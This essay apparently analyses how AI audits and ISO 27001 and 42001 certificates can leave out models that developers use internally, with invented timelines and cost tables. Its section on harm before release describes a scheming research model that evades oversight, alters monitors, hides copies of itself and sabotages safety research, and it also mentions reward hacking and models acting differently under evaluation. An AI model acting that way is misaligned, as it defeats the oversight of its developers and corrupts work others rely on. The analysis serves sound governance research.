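# Coverage gaps when AI assurance leaves out systems used inside the developer

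## What an assurance perimeter is and what counts as internal use

Companies that build the most capable AI systems also use them internally, often before anyone outside can. Their staff use the models to write code, run experiments and help train later models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have tested models through external interfaces before release, without access to the developer's live internal systems. The result can be a coverage gap, in which a company holds a security certificate, publishes a safety policy and passes an outside evaluation, but none of these covers a system that its own engineers use every day.

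### Assurance and its perimeter

Assurance means checking a claim about a system or an organisation and reporting the result to people who must rely on it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the term to accountancy. Another UK government paper, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, counts AI developers among those who can carry out assurance, so the checker can be part of the organisation being checked.

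Britain's yearly roadworthiness test for cars, the MOT, is a familiar example of an assurance perimeter. A trained tester at an authorised garage inspects brakes, tyres, lights, seat belts and other listed items, then enters a pass or a fail in a public database. The government's leaflet for motorists, *Car parts checked at an MOT* (2015), states that the test does not cover the condition of the engine, clutch or gearbox. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) supervises the garages, and its *MOT testing guide for test stations* states that the record relates only to the testable items at the moment of the test. Trailers, works trucks and most unmodified vehicles over 40 years old are among those exempt from the test, but their owners must still keep them roadworthy. A buyer who takes a fresh MOT pass as proof of a sound gearbox has misunderstood what the test covers, even though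 the tester made no mistake.

An assurance perimeter is the boundary around the systems, activities, sites and dates that a check covers. For an AI developer, setting it means deciding first whether the check concerns the whole organisation or one part of it, and then which systems to include. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers rarely run a single model. They keep intermediate versions, internal research models, preview builds for partners, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Anyone who takes the audit's finding to describe the whole company will be misled.

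The choice of activities matters just as much. A company may guard its public interface well but leave its training infrastructure, or the storage that holds its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public product's protections. Dates matter because AI systems change after a check. Brundage and colleagues note that a new tool, a looser filter or a change in routing between models can alter the risk even if the model stays the same, and they want audit findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The choice of risks matters too. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. An auditor who tested only for misuse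 could pass a system that deletes critical files by accident.

Who makes these choices varies. Regulations set the scope of the MOT, so a garage cannot leave out the brakes. In AI, the developer usually has a large say. Outside assessors who see non-public information typically work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public, and according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure in companies with an internal audit department. The chief audit executive proposes an audit plan that sets which functions, processes and systems the auditors will review over the coming months, and the board approves it.

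Somebody also has to check the choice of perimeter. DVSA inspects the garages that carry out MOT tests. Frontier AI had no equivalent in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues proposed an "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. Even with good supervision of auditors, a reviewer would need a list of everything that could have gone inside a perimeter to judge whether it leaves out something important, and only the developer can draw up that list for internal AI systems.

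### Narrow scope, vague wording and concealment

People use the word "gaming" for several kinds of conduct that differ a good deal in blame and in the proof they call for.

The mildest kind of narrowing is open and lawful. A rule-maker or a company leaves something out, the rules allow it, and anyone who relies on the result can read about the exclusion. The MOT leaflet, for example, discloses that the test excludes the gearbox. Identifying a case of this kind takes a scope statement that names what is missing and is available no later than the result, and a rule that permits the omission. Such narrowing can still leave a serious risk unexamined, in which case the remedy is to change the rule.

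Reliance on ambiguous wording is harder to identify. Laws in California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that neither law defines the word, which could refer to how long or how much the model is used, how deeply the company has integrated it, or how far staff rely on its output. A developer whose engineers have used a new model for three weeks might believe in good faith that the duty has not yet begun. Companies' own policies leave similar room for interpretation. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" and Anthropic's to involve external parties "as appropriate". Showing that a developer relied on ambiguity requires a text with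 two reasonable readings and a record that the developer acted on the less demanding one. It also helps to know when the developer adopted that reading, whether it told anyone, and whether it kept to that reading when it was inconvenient.

Showing deliberate concealment requires proof that the company left a system out and that it did so knowingly. Good evidence would be a statement to an assessor that the company's own records contradict, a system that someone removed from the inventory after staff had listed it, or logs that someone altered or withheld. Computing records can justify further questions, but they do not prove concealment by themselves. Brundage and colleagues write that a company that cannot account for all its computing power may be trying to mislead its auditors, or may simply not understand its own activities.

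The likelihood of concealment is a matter of judgement. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, concede that outsiders may find a developer's report on its internal models hard to verify, and that a developer could understate the risks. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published statements leave a record that others can later hold against the company. That argument is weaker for omissions than for false statements, since a system that no document mentions leaves no such record.

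Many coverage gaps involve no gaming. Brundage and colleagues stress that auditors often drift unintentionally towards whatever is easiest to examine. When a report leaves out an internal model, the omission may therefore be an honest mistake, and readers cannot infer a motive from it alone.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Internal deployment broadly means using an AI system inside the organisation that built it, while external deployment means making it available to customers, partners or the public. Researchers disagree about whether a system available both inside and outside the organisation still counts as internal.

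*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording and add that the system must be in operation, performing tasks and generating value, which separates deployment from development. Because this definition requires exclusivity, a system no longer counts as internally deployed once outsiders can use it too.

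The rival definition is based on the work a model does, regardless of who else has access to it. In their disclosure paper, Charnock and colleagues count any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside a developer, meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research and development, machine learning engineering, training data generation, model evaluation, alignment and safety research, and core infrastructure maintenance.

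Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is available to customers and also used inside the company. OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for a Codex release. The table compares that case with three hypothetical variations on the same model.

| Situation of the model | Exclusive definition | Privileged-task definition |
|---|---|---|
| Only staff can use it; it debugs a training run | Counts | Counts |
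| Customers can use it too; staff use it to debug a training run | Does not count | Counts |
| Only staff can use it; it analyses customers' behaviour to increase engagement | Counts | Does not count |
| Customers can use it too; staff use it for routine emails | Does not count | Does not count |

Charnock and colleagues give the second row as their main reason for breaking with the earlier literature. Outsiders want to know how much autonomy a model has inside the company and what controls apply to it, and the answers matter just as much if the model is also sold to customers. The exclusive definition is also a weak boundary for assurance because, read literally, it would let a developer end coverage by giving a single customer access.

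The third row counts against the privileged-task definition. Kwon and Casper treat the analysis of detailed user data as a high-stakes internal use, but it is not on the list of privileged tasks. Charnock and colleagues expect the omission to matter little, because a model reserved for the developer will very likely do privileged work as well. That is a prediction about how companies behave, and it would be wrong for a specialised model built only to study users. Charnock and colleagues prefer to discuss the particular dangers of secrecy, such as the theft of a model whose abilities nobody outside the developer has measured, separately under "unreleased models".

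Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Charnock and colleagues count models, while Stix and colleagues count systems, which include prompts and retrieval databases as well as the model's weights. If systems are what count, a Codex model with internal prompts and access to OpenAI's internal data could be a different system from the Codex that customers use, and one available only to OpenAI. The exclusive definition would then cover the second row after all. But a developer could just as easily describe the two as one product, so a rule that used the exclusive definition would have to state which description applies.

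Narrower definitions of internal use may also leave out testing. A model being tested is the object of an evaluation, so it is doubtful whether it "performs" a privileged task, and under Kwon and Casper's version it may not yet be in operation. This matters in practice because the models that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during internal testing at OpenAI. The later paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues uses a wider term, "internal AI use", which covers a developer's use of models anywhere in its research, development and operations, including internal testing. The wider definition is safer for comparing perimeters, because a narrow one would exclude some systems before anyone had asked whether they were risky.

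### How internal systems differ from released ones

A model used inside its developer often runs in a different configuration from the version that customers receive. Released systems usually have training that makes them refuse harmful requests, along with content filters and restrictions on use. For research, developers also keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues expect internal safeguards to be weaker in general, because safeguards often reduce a model's capability and because a company has less reputation at stake with its own staff than with the public. Some developers do take precautions with internal use. Charnock and colleagues record that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress-testing before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding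 agents. But because the configurations often differ, tests of the released version may reveal little about the safeguards on the internal one.

Permissions can differ even more. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read a company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Staff may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request. An employee who can do this could tell the system to serve the employee's own interests. Internal systems' tasks range from answering a researcher's queries to running whole projects as what Stix and colleagues call a virtual worker. The change has gone furthest in software. By January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the AI-generated share of the company's internal code at about 90%.

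Outsiders see little of how developers use AI systems internally. A released product attracts user complaints, independent research, press coverage and competitors' attention regardless of what its maker publishes, but an internal system attracts none of these. Staff can also train an internal system further on company code, connect it to other tools or split it into variants without giving it a new version number, so outsiders have no obvious date on which to ask for a new check.

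The same lack of visibility limits the evidence for this contrast. Stix and colleagues called their account speculative in 2025 and found no public evidence on what internal systems could reach. Better information has begun to arrive from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such access is still unusual, and general statements about how internal systems operate still depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

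### Safety frameworks and obligations that begin at release

Two kinds of rule largely determine whether a check covers internal systems. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Because developers write their own frameworks, they decide whether a safeguard is required when a model reaches a certain capability, when staff start using it, or only when customers do. An obligation's trigger is the event or threshold that makes it apply.

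A release-based obligation takes effect when a system is deployed externally. Kwon and Casper trace this approach to the regulation of ordinary products, where development ends before use begins, the danger comes from use by outsiders, and duties begin when the product enters the market. But a developer can use an AI model internally well before releasing it. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. A duty that began at release would have covered none of that time.

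## How AI that does AI research can cause harm before any release

Months of internal use before release matter because models can do harm before they reach customers. A model with the wrong goals can damage safety research or the training of its successor. A company's capabilities can grow faster than outsiders realise, a few insiders can misuse a system that nobody else knows about, and thieves can copy a valuable model before its launch.

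Much of the concern comes from automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides this work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from AI helping with one of these activities to AI carrying out all of them.

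In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios in detail. In one, humans lose control of a model that automates research. In the other, people with access to such a model gather power that nobody outside can see or check. They chose a narrow scope, so they discuss theft and rogue employees mainly in footnotes.

### Sabotage by a misaligned research model

A model is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. This can happen because training rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to real work. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a system covertly pursues unintended goals while appearing to cooperate.

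In their scenario, developers give a model the broad task of improving AI R&D. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more resources and autonomy. Then it runs into ethics reviews, legal questions and staff who disagree about its objectives. Whenever it works around a rule or secures extra computing power, it gets more of its task done, which reinforces the behaviour until evading oversight and gathering resources become settled tendencies. The model could then alter monitoring systems, hide copies of itself, or sabotage the safety research most likely to expose it. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned or compromised model could write exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors.

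To cause this kind of harm, a model needs a harmful tendency, permission to change code, data or experiments, and enough skill to make the damage look like ordinary work. The people and programs that review its output must also miss the damage. Researchers have seen models scheme in controlled settings, but Stix and colleagues describe some of this scheming as incompetent, and staged tests give little idea of how often models would scheme in daily work. The evidence that monitoring can fail is firmer. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

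A model can also cause harm without any plan to deceive. Chan and colleagues point to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. A research model that does this could make a safety method pass its test without making the method work.

All of this harm happens before a release check, and some of it may weaken that check. If the model helped write its successor's safety tests, assessors may be using faulty tests. Chan and colleagues also note that models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. A clean result at release would therefore not show what the model had done to the company's code in the months before. Outsiders can also be harmed, as Hugging Face was in the July 2026 break-in.

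### Capability growth that outsiders cannot see

Once a model speeds up research, the company can use it to build a better model, then use that one to build the next. Stix and colleagues illustrate the effect with algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, developers need only a third of the computing power to train a model to the same performance. Stix and colleagues take an estimate that efficiency triples every year, then suppose that an automated research model raises the yearly gain to ninefold. Since 9^0.5 = 3, the company would make a year's ordinary progress in six months.

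This would double the speed of progress on an exponential curve, because the same gain would take half as long, though Stix and colleagues call it a tripling of the rate of progress. Tripling the speed would multiply efficiency by 27 each year and fit a year's progress into four months. The calculation also assumes that automation has a large effect, so it illustrates what acceleration would mean but is not evidence that acceleration will happen.

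AI progress can speed up unseen only if AI accelerates research as a whole, not just the writing of code. The company also needs enough computing power to test the resulting ideas, and outsiders must lack information about its internal models. Gains from better software are easier to keep secret because they require little new hardware, so the data centre construction and chip purchases that outsiders can track might look normal.

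The harm in this case is lost time to prepare. A release check could measure the finished model accurately, but governments and the public would get the results after the growth had happened, when the developer might already be using a stronger system.

Oversight inside the company could also fall behind. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much people achieve. Automation could narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and software can monitor their work continuously. But it could widen it by producing more code than people can review or by making researchers less familiar with the systems they supervise.

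### Misuse by insiders and theft

*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a power-accumulation scenario that doesn't require a misaligned model. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system. They may use it harmlessly at first, but later they use it to write persuasive messages, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and run complicated schemes. In the extreme case, they attempt a coup against an elected government. A small group could attempt this because AI systems could do much of the work that takes many human conspirators in a traditional coup.

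This scenario depends on a large lead in capability, a version of the model that follows any instruction, and no one outside the group being able to see what it is doing. Lesser misuse requires a much smaller lead. Stix and colleagues mention, for example, an employee who subtly changes training data so that later generations of the model stay loyal to that employee.

The harm happens before release, and the insiders may never release the model. Assessors who ask what customers could do with a product have no reason to look into what five staff members did with a different version months earlier. They might detect a planted loyalty, but only if it survived into the released model and their tests happened to reveal it.

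Theft requires a model worth stealing, weights on a system that an attacker can reach, and an attacker skilled enough to extract them. Models worth stealing already exist. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cyber defence effort. A thief could use the same ability for attacks.

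Assessors may inspect a company's security when it releases a model, but they cannot recover a copy stolen before then. Companies have accepted that this risk starts before release. Stix and colleagues report that by 2025, 20 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to invest in protecting unreleased model weights.

### How much AI research AI already does

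Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects, including staff surveys, the division of computing power between activities, and a list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval. One metric would count attempts by AI systems to subvert real research. Another would track defects in AI-produced work under different levels of review. They recommend reading the metrics together, because each has weaknesses that others can offset. For example, heavy use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects are also rising.

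Anthropic has published such figures twice in 2026, in its June article and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) and a Chinese-language article by Yang Chen (2026) for the news site Wallstreetcn reported the September results. The table gives the main figures from both releases.

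| Period in 2026 | What Anthropic measured | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Poll of 130 research staff: output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | Median estimate of about 4 times | Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower |
| April to June | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Overstates productivity, because it counts quantity |
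| May | Share of merged production code that Claude wrote | More than 80% | Leaves out scripts and experimental code |
| May | Success rate in the most open-ended coding sessions | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Another Claude model judges success |
| August | Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Humans still set the task and supervise |

Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the R&D that Anthropic measured, but did none of it with full autonomy.

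According to the September figures, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering in August. Yang reports that monitoring software blocked roughly one in every 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 21,000 in a month. Yang points out that this rate does not measure errors or dangerous behaviour. It also cannot show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

Other companies have disclosed fewer details. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of Google's new code. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted.

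These figures are better evidence of heavy use than of faster progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research disputes this estimate and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a real fourfold gain in March would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace. Yet Anthropic described its research in its August 2026 Risk Report as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Either staff overestimated their own gains, or extra output adds less to progress than Redwood supposes.

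Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. It grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round on 17 November, in which none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch's staff analyse AI and do not train frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence about AI R&D.

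None of these measurements shows when automation has gone too far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises the metrics of Chan and colleagues for not specifying a clear level at which risk becomes excessive, and calls them lagging proxies. That description is too broad, since Chan and colleagues include capability tests meant to give early warning. The paper's criticism that none of Anthropic's metrics measures whether staff understand the work that agents produce is harder to answer.

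### Objections to acceleration

Computing power may limit progress no matter how many researchers a company has, because thousands of automated researchers would compete for the same chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues accept that this could reduce any acceleration.

The usual reply is that better algorithms get more out of existing chips, and models have become good at finding them. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real-world training speed-ups, which weakens the reply. Finding the next improvement in frontier training may itself require expensive experiments.

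Slow experiments also restrict how much AI can speed up research, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. This is known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent waiting for training runs. If AI cut the time for all other work to zero, the project would still take four weeks, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

Companies can respond by running more experiments in parallel or by removing whatever holds up the work. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change, and in a retrospective analysis it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. But a company that dropped human review altogether would lose one of its defences against sabotage.

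The objection with the best current evidence is that AI systems have weak research judgement. Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals. It asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

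Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes persistence more than inspiration. People who only set directions could then steer far more work than before, and models' judgement may also improve. In an experiment published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the researchers had defined, over 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. For now, Anthropic's argument holds better for well-specified experiments than for open-ended research.

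AI capabilities have improved faster in recent years, but automation was probably not the original cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic was a low single-digit percentage until February 2025.

If progress does not accelerate, there is no threat of runaway growth out of public view, though outsiders would still learn of each model months late. A model could still sabotage code or data, because that requires only access and weak supervision. Theft also remains possible, since current models are already worth stealing. Insiders could still use an unrestricted model for hacking, fraud or tampering with training. A seizure of state power becomes much less plausible, because it depends on a lead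 that ordinary progress is unlikely to provide.

### An invented timeline of five months

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on 1 March and releases it on 1 August. Outside assessors test the release version from 18 to 31 July. The example assumes that progress does not accelerate and that the number of agents stays constant within each month. An agent-day is one agent running for one day.

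| Month | Agents running | Agent-days | New exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 500 | 15,500 | Agents write and debug research code |
| April | 1,000 | 30,000 | From 1 April, agents generate training data for the successor |
| May | 2,000 | 62,000 | From 1 May, five insiders can use a version that refuses nothing |
| June | 3,000 | 90,000 | On 10 June, an intruder copies the weights |
| July | 4,000 | 124,000 | Assessors start work on 18 July |

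The developer uses the model internally for 153 days before release, for a total of 321,500 agent-days. The assessors start after 139 days, when 265,500 agent-days have already passed. Even a flawless test of the model would come after 83% of the pre-release agent-days.

On release day, the agents have been producing data for the successor for 122 days. The insiders have had their unrestricted version for 92 days, and the assessors have never tested it. The thief has held the weights for 52 days. Harm was possible throughout these periods, though there might have been no sabotage or misuse. The assessors cannot rule out either one through the release check, because they examine the product and not the record of its use.

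A bad result in July might persuade the developer to cancel the release, which would protect customers. But a rule that applies only at release would not stop staff from using the model in August, and agent-days would continue to accumulate.

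## ISO 27001 certificates and the scope the holder chooses

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, the company seeking a certificate decides which parts of its business the auditor will examine. An auditor could inspect a developer's research computers in the first week of a model's internal use, before any product release, and return every year, but the standard does not require this. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the scope of their certificates mostly by the products they sell.

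### How certification works

ISO 27001, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for an information security management system (ISMS). An ISMS is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records that an organisation uses to identify and deal with threats to its information, so that the information stays confidential, intact and available. A certificate confirms that the organisation runs its ISMS as the standard requires, but not that any particular computer can withstand an attack.

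Clause 4.3 of the standard requires the organisation to set and record the boundaries of its information security management system. When setting them, it must consider its circumstances, the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties, and the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of other organisations. For instance, if a certified web service runs in a rented data centre, the organisation must consider the service's dependence on the data centre and the interface between them, but it does not have to include the data centre within the boundaries.

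Under the definitions that ISO (2024) published with its rules for certifiers, a management system can cover a whole organisation or only specific functions or sections of it. Part of a company can also count as an organisation. A product division could therefore hold an ISO 27001 certificate and deal with the company's research division much as it would with a supplier.

In *ISO 27001 and Right Fit For Risk (RFFR)*, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asks firms that run employment services for the government to describe in their scope document the services, sites, key systems, subcontractors and information involved. It also asks how information moves between systems and what stops sensitive data from spilling into systems outside the boundary. The department warns that software developers often overlook test environments, and that real data copied into one needs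 the same protection as in the live system.

After setting the scope, the organisation assesses the risks inside it and chooses controls, which are measures such as access restrictions, backups or staff training. It lists these in a Statement of Applicability, with reasons for leaving out any control from Annex A, the standard's reference list. A company could adopt all 93 controls in Annex A and still leave most of its computers outside the ISMS, because the scope determines which places and activities the ISMS covers.

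A certification body, usually a private firm that a national accreditation body supervises, then sends auditors, who read the documents, interview staff and sample records to see whether the controls operate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Audits can extend beyond the client's own premises. In its *Technical circular DC N° 39/2024* (2024), Accredia, which accredits certifiers in Italy, tells them to check how a client secures the outside data centres and cloud services it uses. If a supplier has no accredited certificate of its own, the auditor must examine the site.

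Accredia also requires the scope wording on a certificate to cite the Statement of Applicability and its version. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Microsoft follows the same pattern, citing version 2024.01 of the statement. It covers the ISMS supporting Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, "including their development, operations, and infrastructure", and lists the sites over six pages. Queen Mary University of London's *Scope of ISO 27001 project* sets a much narrower scope, covering only the managed information systems that the IT Services department provides to the university. A computer that a physics laboratory bought and ran itself would fall outside that scope. A customer who sees only "ISO 27001 certified" on a website cannot tell whether the scope is broad or narrow.

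### What the rules forbid

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds requirements for information security. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certificate must describe its scope without misleading or ambiguous wording. Certifiers must also forbid clients to imply that a certificate covers activities or sites outside its scope, and must act against clients who do.

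ISO/IEC 27006:2015 required certifiers to ensure that the client had clearly defined its scope and that its risk assessment extended to the boundaries of that scope. If a service was only partly within scope, such as a database shared with another organisation, the client had to address the interface in its information security management system and its risk assessment. CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* reports that the requirements for conducting audits remained largely unchanged in the 2024 edition.

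These rules govern how a company describes its boundary and handles whatever crosses it, but they do not oblige the company to include its riskiest system. Ryan Mackie, who ran Schellman's ISO certification practice and whose name appears on the Microsoft certificate, wrote in *To Include or Not to Include* (2016) that an organisation "is free to scope their ISMS as it suits". He was discussing a software company with servers in rented space in India, Ireland and Germany. The company could leave those sites out and avoid the cost of audit visits, but the certificate could not then list them. The auditor would still test the software controls on the servers.

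An auditor has grounds to object when the security of the certified service depends on something the scope excludes. If researchers could log in to the servers that hold customer data, for example, the client would have to address that access. But the audit would cover only the risk to the certified service, not what the researchers' own models might do elsewhere in the company.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have certified

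AI developers also hold certificates under a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which applies the management-system approach to developing, providing and using AI. It too lets the organisation choose the scope. The organisation must also identify its role, for example as a producer that develops AI systems or a provider that supplies them to others.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page says its ISO 27001 certificate covers the management systems that support the OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists the same three services and makes the certificate publicly available. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, also marks Codex, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers as in scope. OpenAI may have widened the certificate's scope, or it may treat the extra products as forms of the original three.

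Every row in that list is a product for business or government customers. The list has no row for a research cluster or for the consumer version of ChatGPT. A blank cell means "not in scope or not applicable", so readers cannot always tell whether OpenAI left a listed product out or the standard did not fit. The list marks Codex as a product but gives no information about the copies that OpenAI's own researchers use, their permissions or the computers they work on.

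The ISO 42001 description is broader. OpenAI states that its AI management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", in its roles as producer and provider. A producer develops models, so the management system could plausibly cover training. It is debatable whether a model that OpenAI uses only internally counts as a "business" model.

Anthropic's public descriptions give less detail. Its announcement that Schellman had certified it under ISO 42001 (Anthropic, 2025) mentions policies for AI systems that it designs, develops and deploys. This could include research models, but the announcement does not state the certificate's scope and refers readers to the certificate in the company's Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) does not give a scope either. Anthropic mentions its ISO 27001 certificate in a help article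 about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API.

| Certificate | Published description | Research clusters and training systems | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ISO 27001 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu; more products in the July 2026 list | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| OpenAI, ISO 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models | Unmentioned, though the producer role includes development | Unclear |
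| Anthropic, ISO 27001 | Listed in an article on commercial products | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Anthropic, ISO 42001 | "AI management system", with no scope statement | Unmentioned, though the announcement refers to development | Unmentioned |

None of these descriptions expressly excludes research systems, so those systems could still be in scope. Staff accounts, laptops and code repositories often serve both products and research, so an ISMS may cover parts of the research side because a product depends on them. The full certificates and Statements of Applicability may settle some of this, but the published descriptions alone give an outsider no basis for assuming that an auditor examined a training cluster. *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, from the reseller Carahsoft, suggests that production and research systems are separate. It states that all API processing takes place in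 a "production environment", which ordinarily means the computers that serve customers, and that auditors assessed this environment under SOC 2, an American scheme for reporting on a service company's controls.

### An invented developer with a valid certificate

Suppose a company called Alder has 50,000 business customers. Its product platform serves 48,000 of them. The other 2,000 use a preview service that runs on Alder's research cluster, which also stores the weights of three unreleased models. Alder also runs 3,000 agents internally. They write training code, generate data for the next model and propose changes to the product platform.

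Alder defines the scope of its ISMS as "provision of the model API and chat service from the product platform, in accordance with Statement of Applicability version 3". It identifies two interfaces, one where finished weights pass from the cluster to the platform and one where agents submit code to the platform. Alder requires a digital signature on every weight file and a person's approval for every code change. The auditor samples 40 approvals, finds them in order and recommends certification. The certificate is accurate, and it covers the service that 96% of customers use.

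Those controls protect the platform from the research side but do not protect the research side itself. A thief who copies unreleased weights from the cluster never passes through either interface, and neither does an agent that corrupts the next model's training data. An employee can misuse an unreleased model without using the platform.

The table illustrates the difference with invented figures. Expected cost is the chance of an event in a year multiplied by its cost.

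| Event | Where | Chance per year | Cost | Expected cost per year | Inside the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of customer data | Product platform | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Leak of preview customers' data | Research cluster | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | No |
| Theft of unreleased weights | Research cluster | 2% | $2 billion | $40 million | No |
| Sabotage of the next model's training | Agent fleet | 1% | $3 billion | $30 million | No |

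The expected cost is $76 million a year, of which the certified scope covers $5 million, or about 7%. This result depends heavily on the two rare and expensive events. If each were ten times less likely, the total would fall to $13 million and the certificate would cover 38% of it. The certificate covers 96% of customers in both cases, but that figure does not reveal the gap because the largest dangers do not come from serving customers.

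Alder could extend its scope to the cluster and the fleet. An auditor would then examine who can read the weights, whether the company logs what its agents do, and how quickly it withdraws permissions that nobody needs. This would help most against theft and less against sabotage, because ISO 27001 has no test of whether an agent has harmful goals. An auditor could confirm that people review the agents' code and still not know whether the reviewers would recognise a hidden flaw.

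### Breaches that ran through uncertified systems

No regulator appears to have published a decision that traces a breach to a system left out of an ISO 27001 certificate. The most similar cases arose under other schemes.

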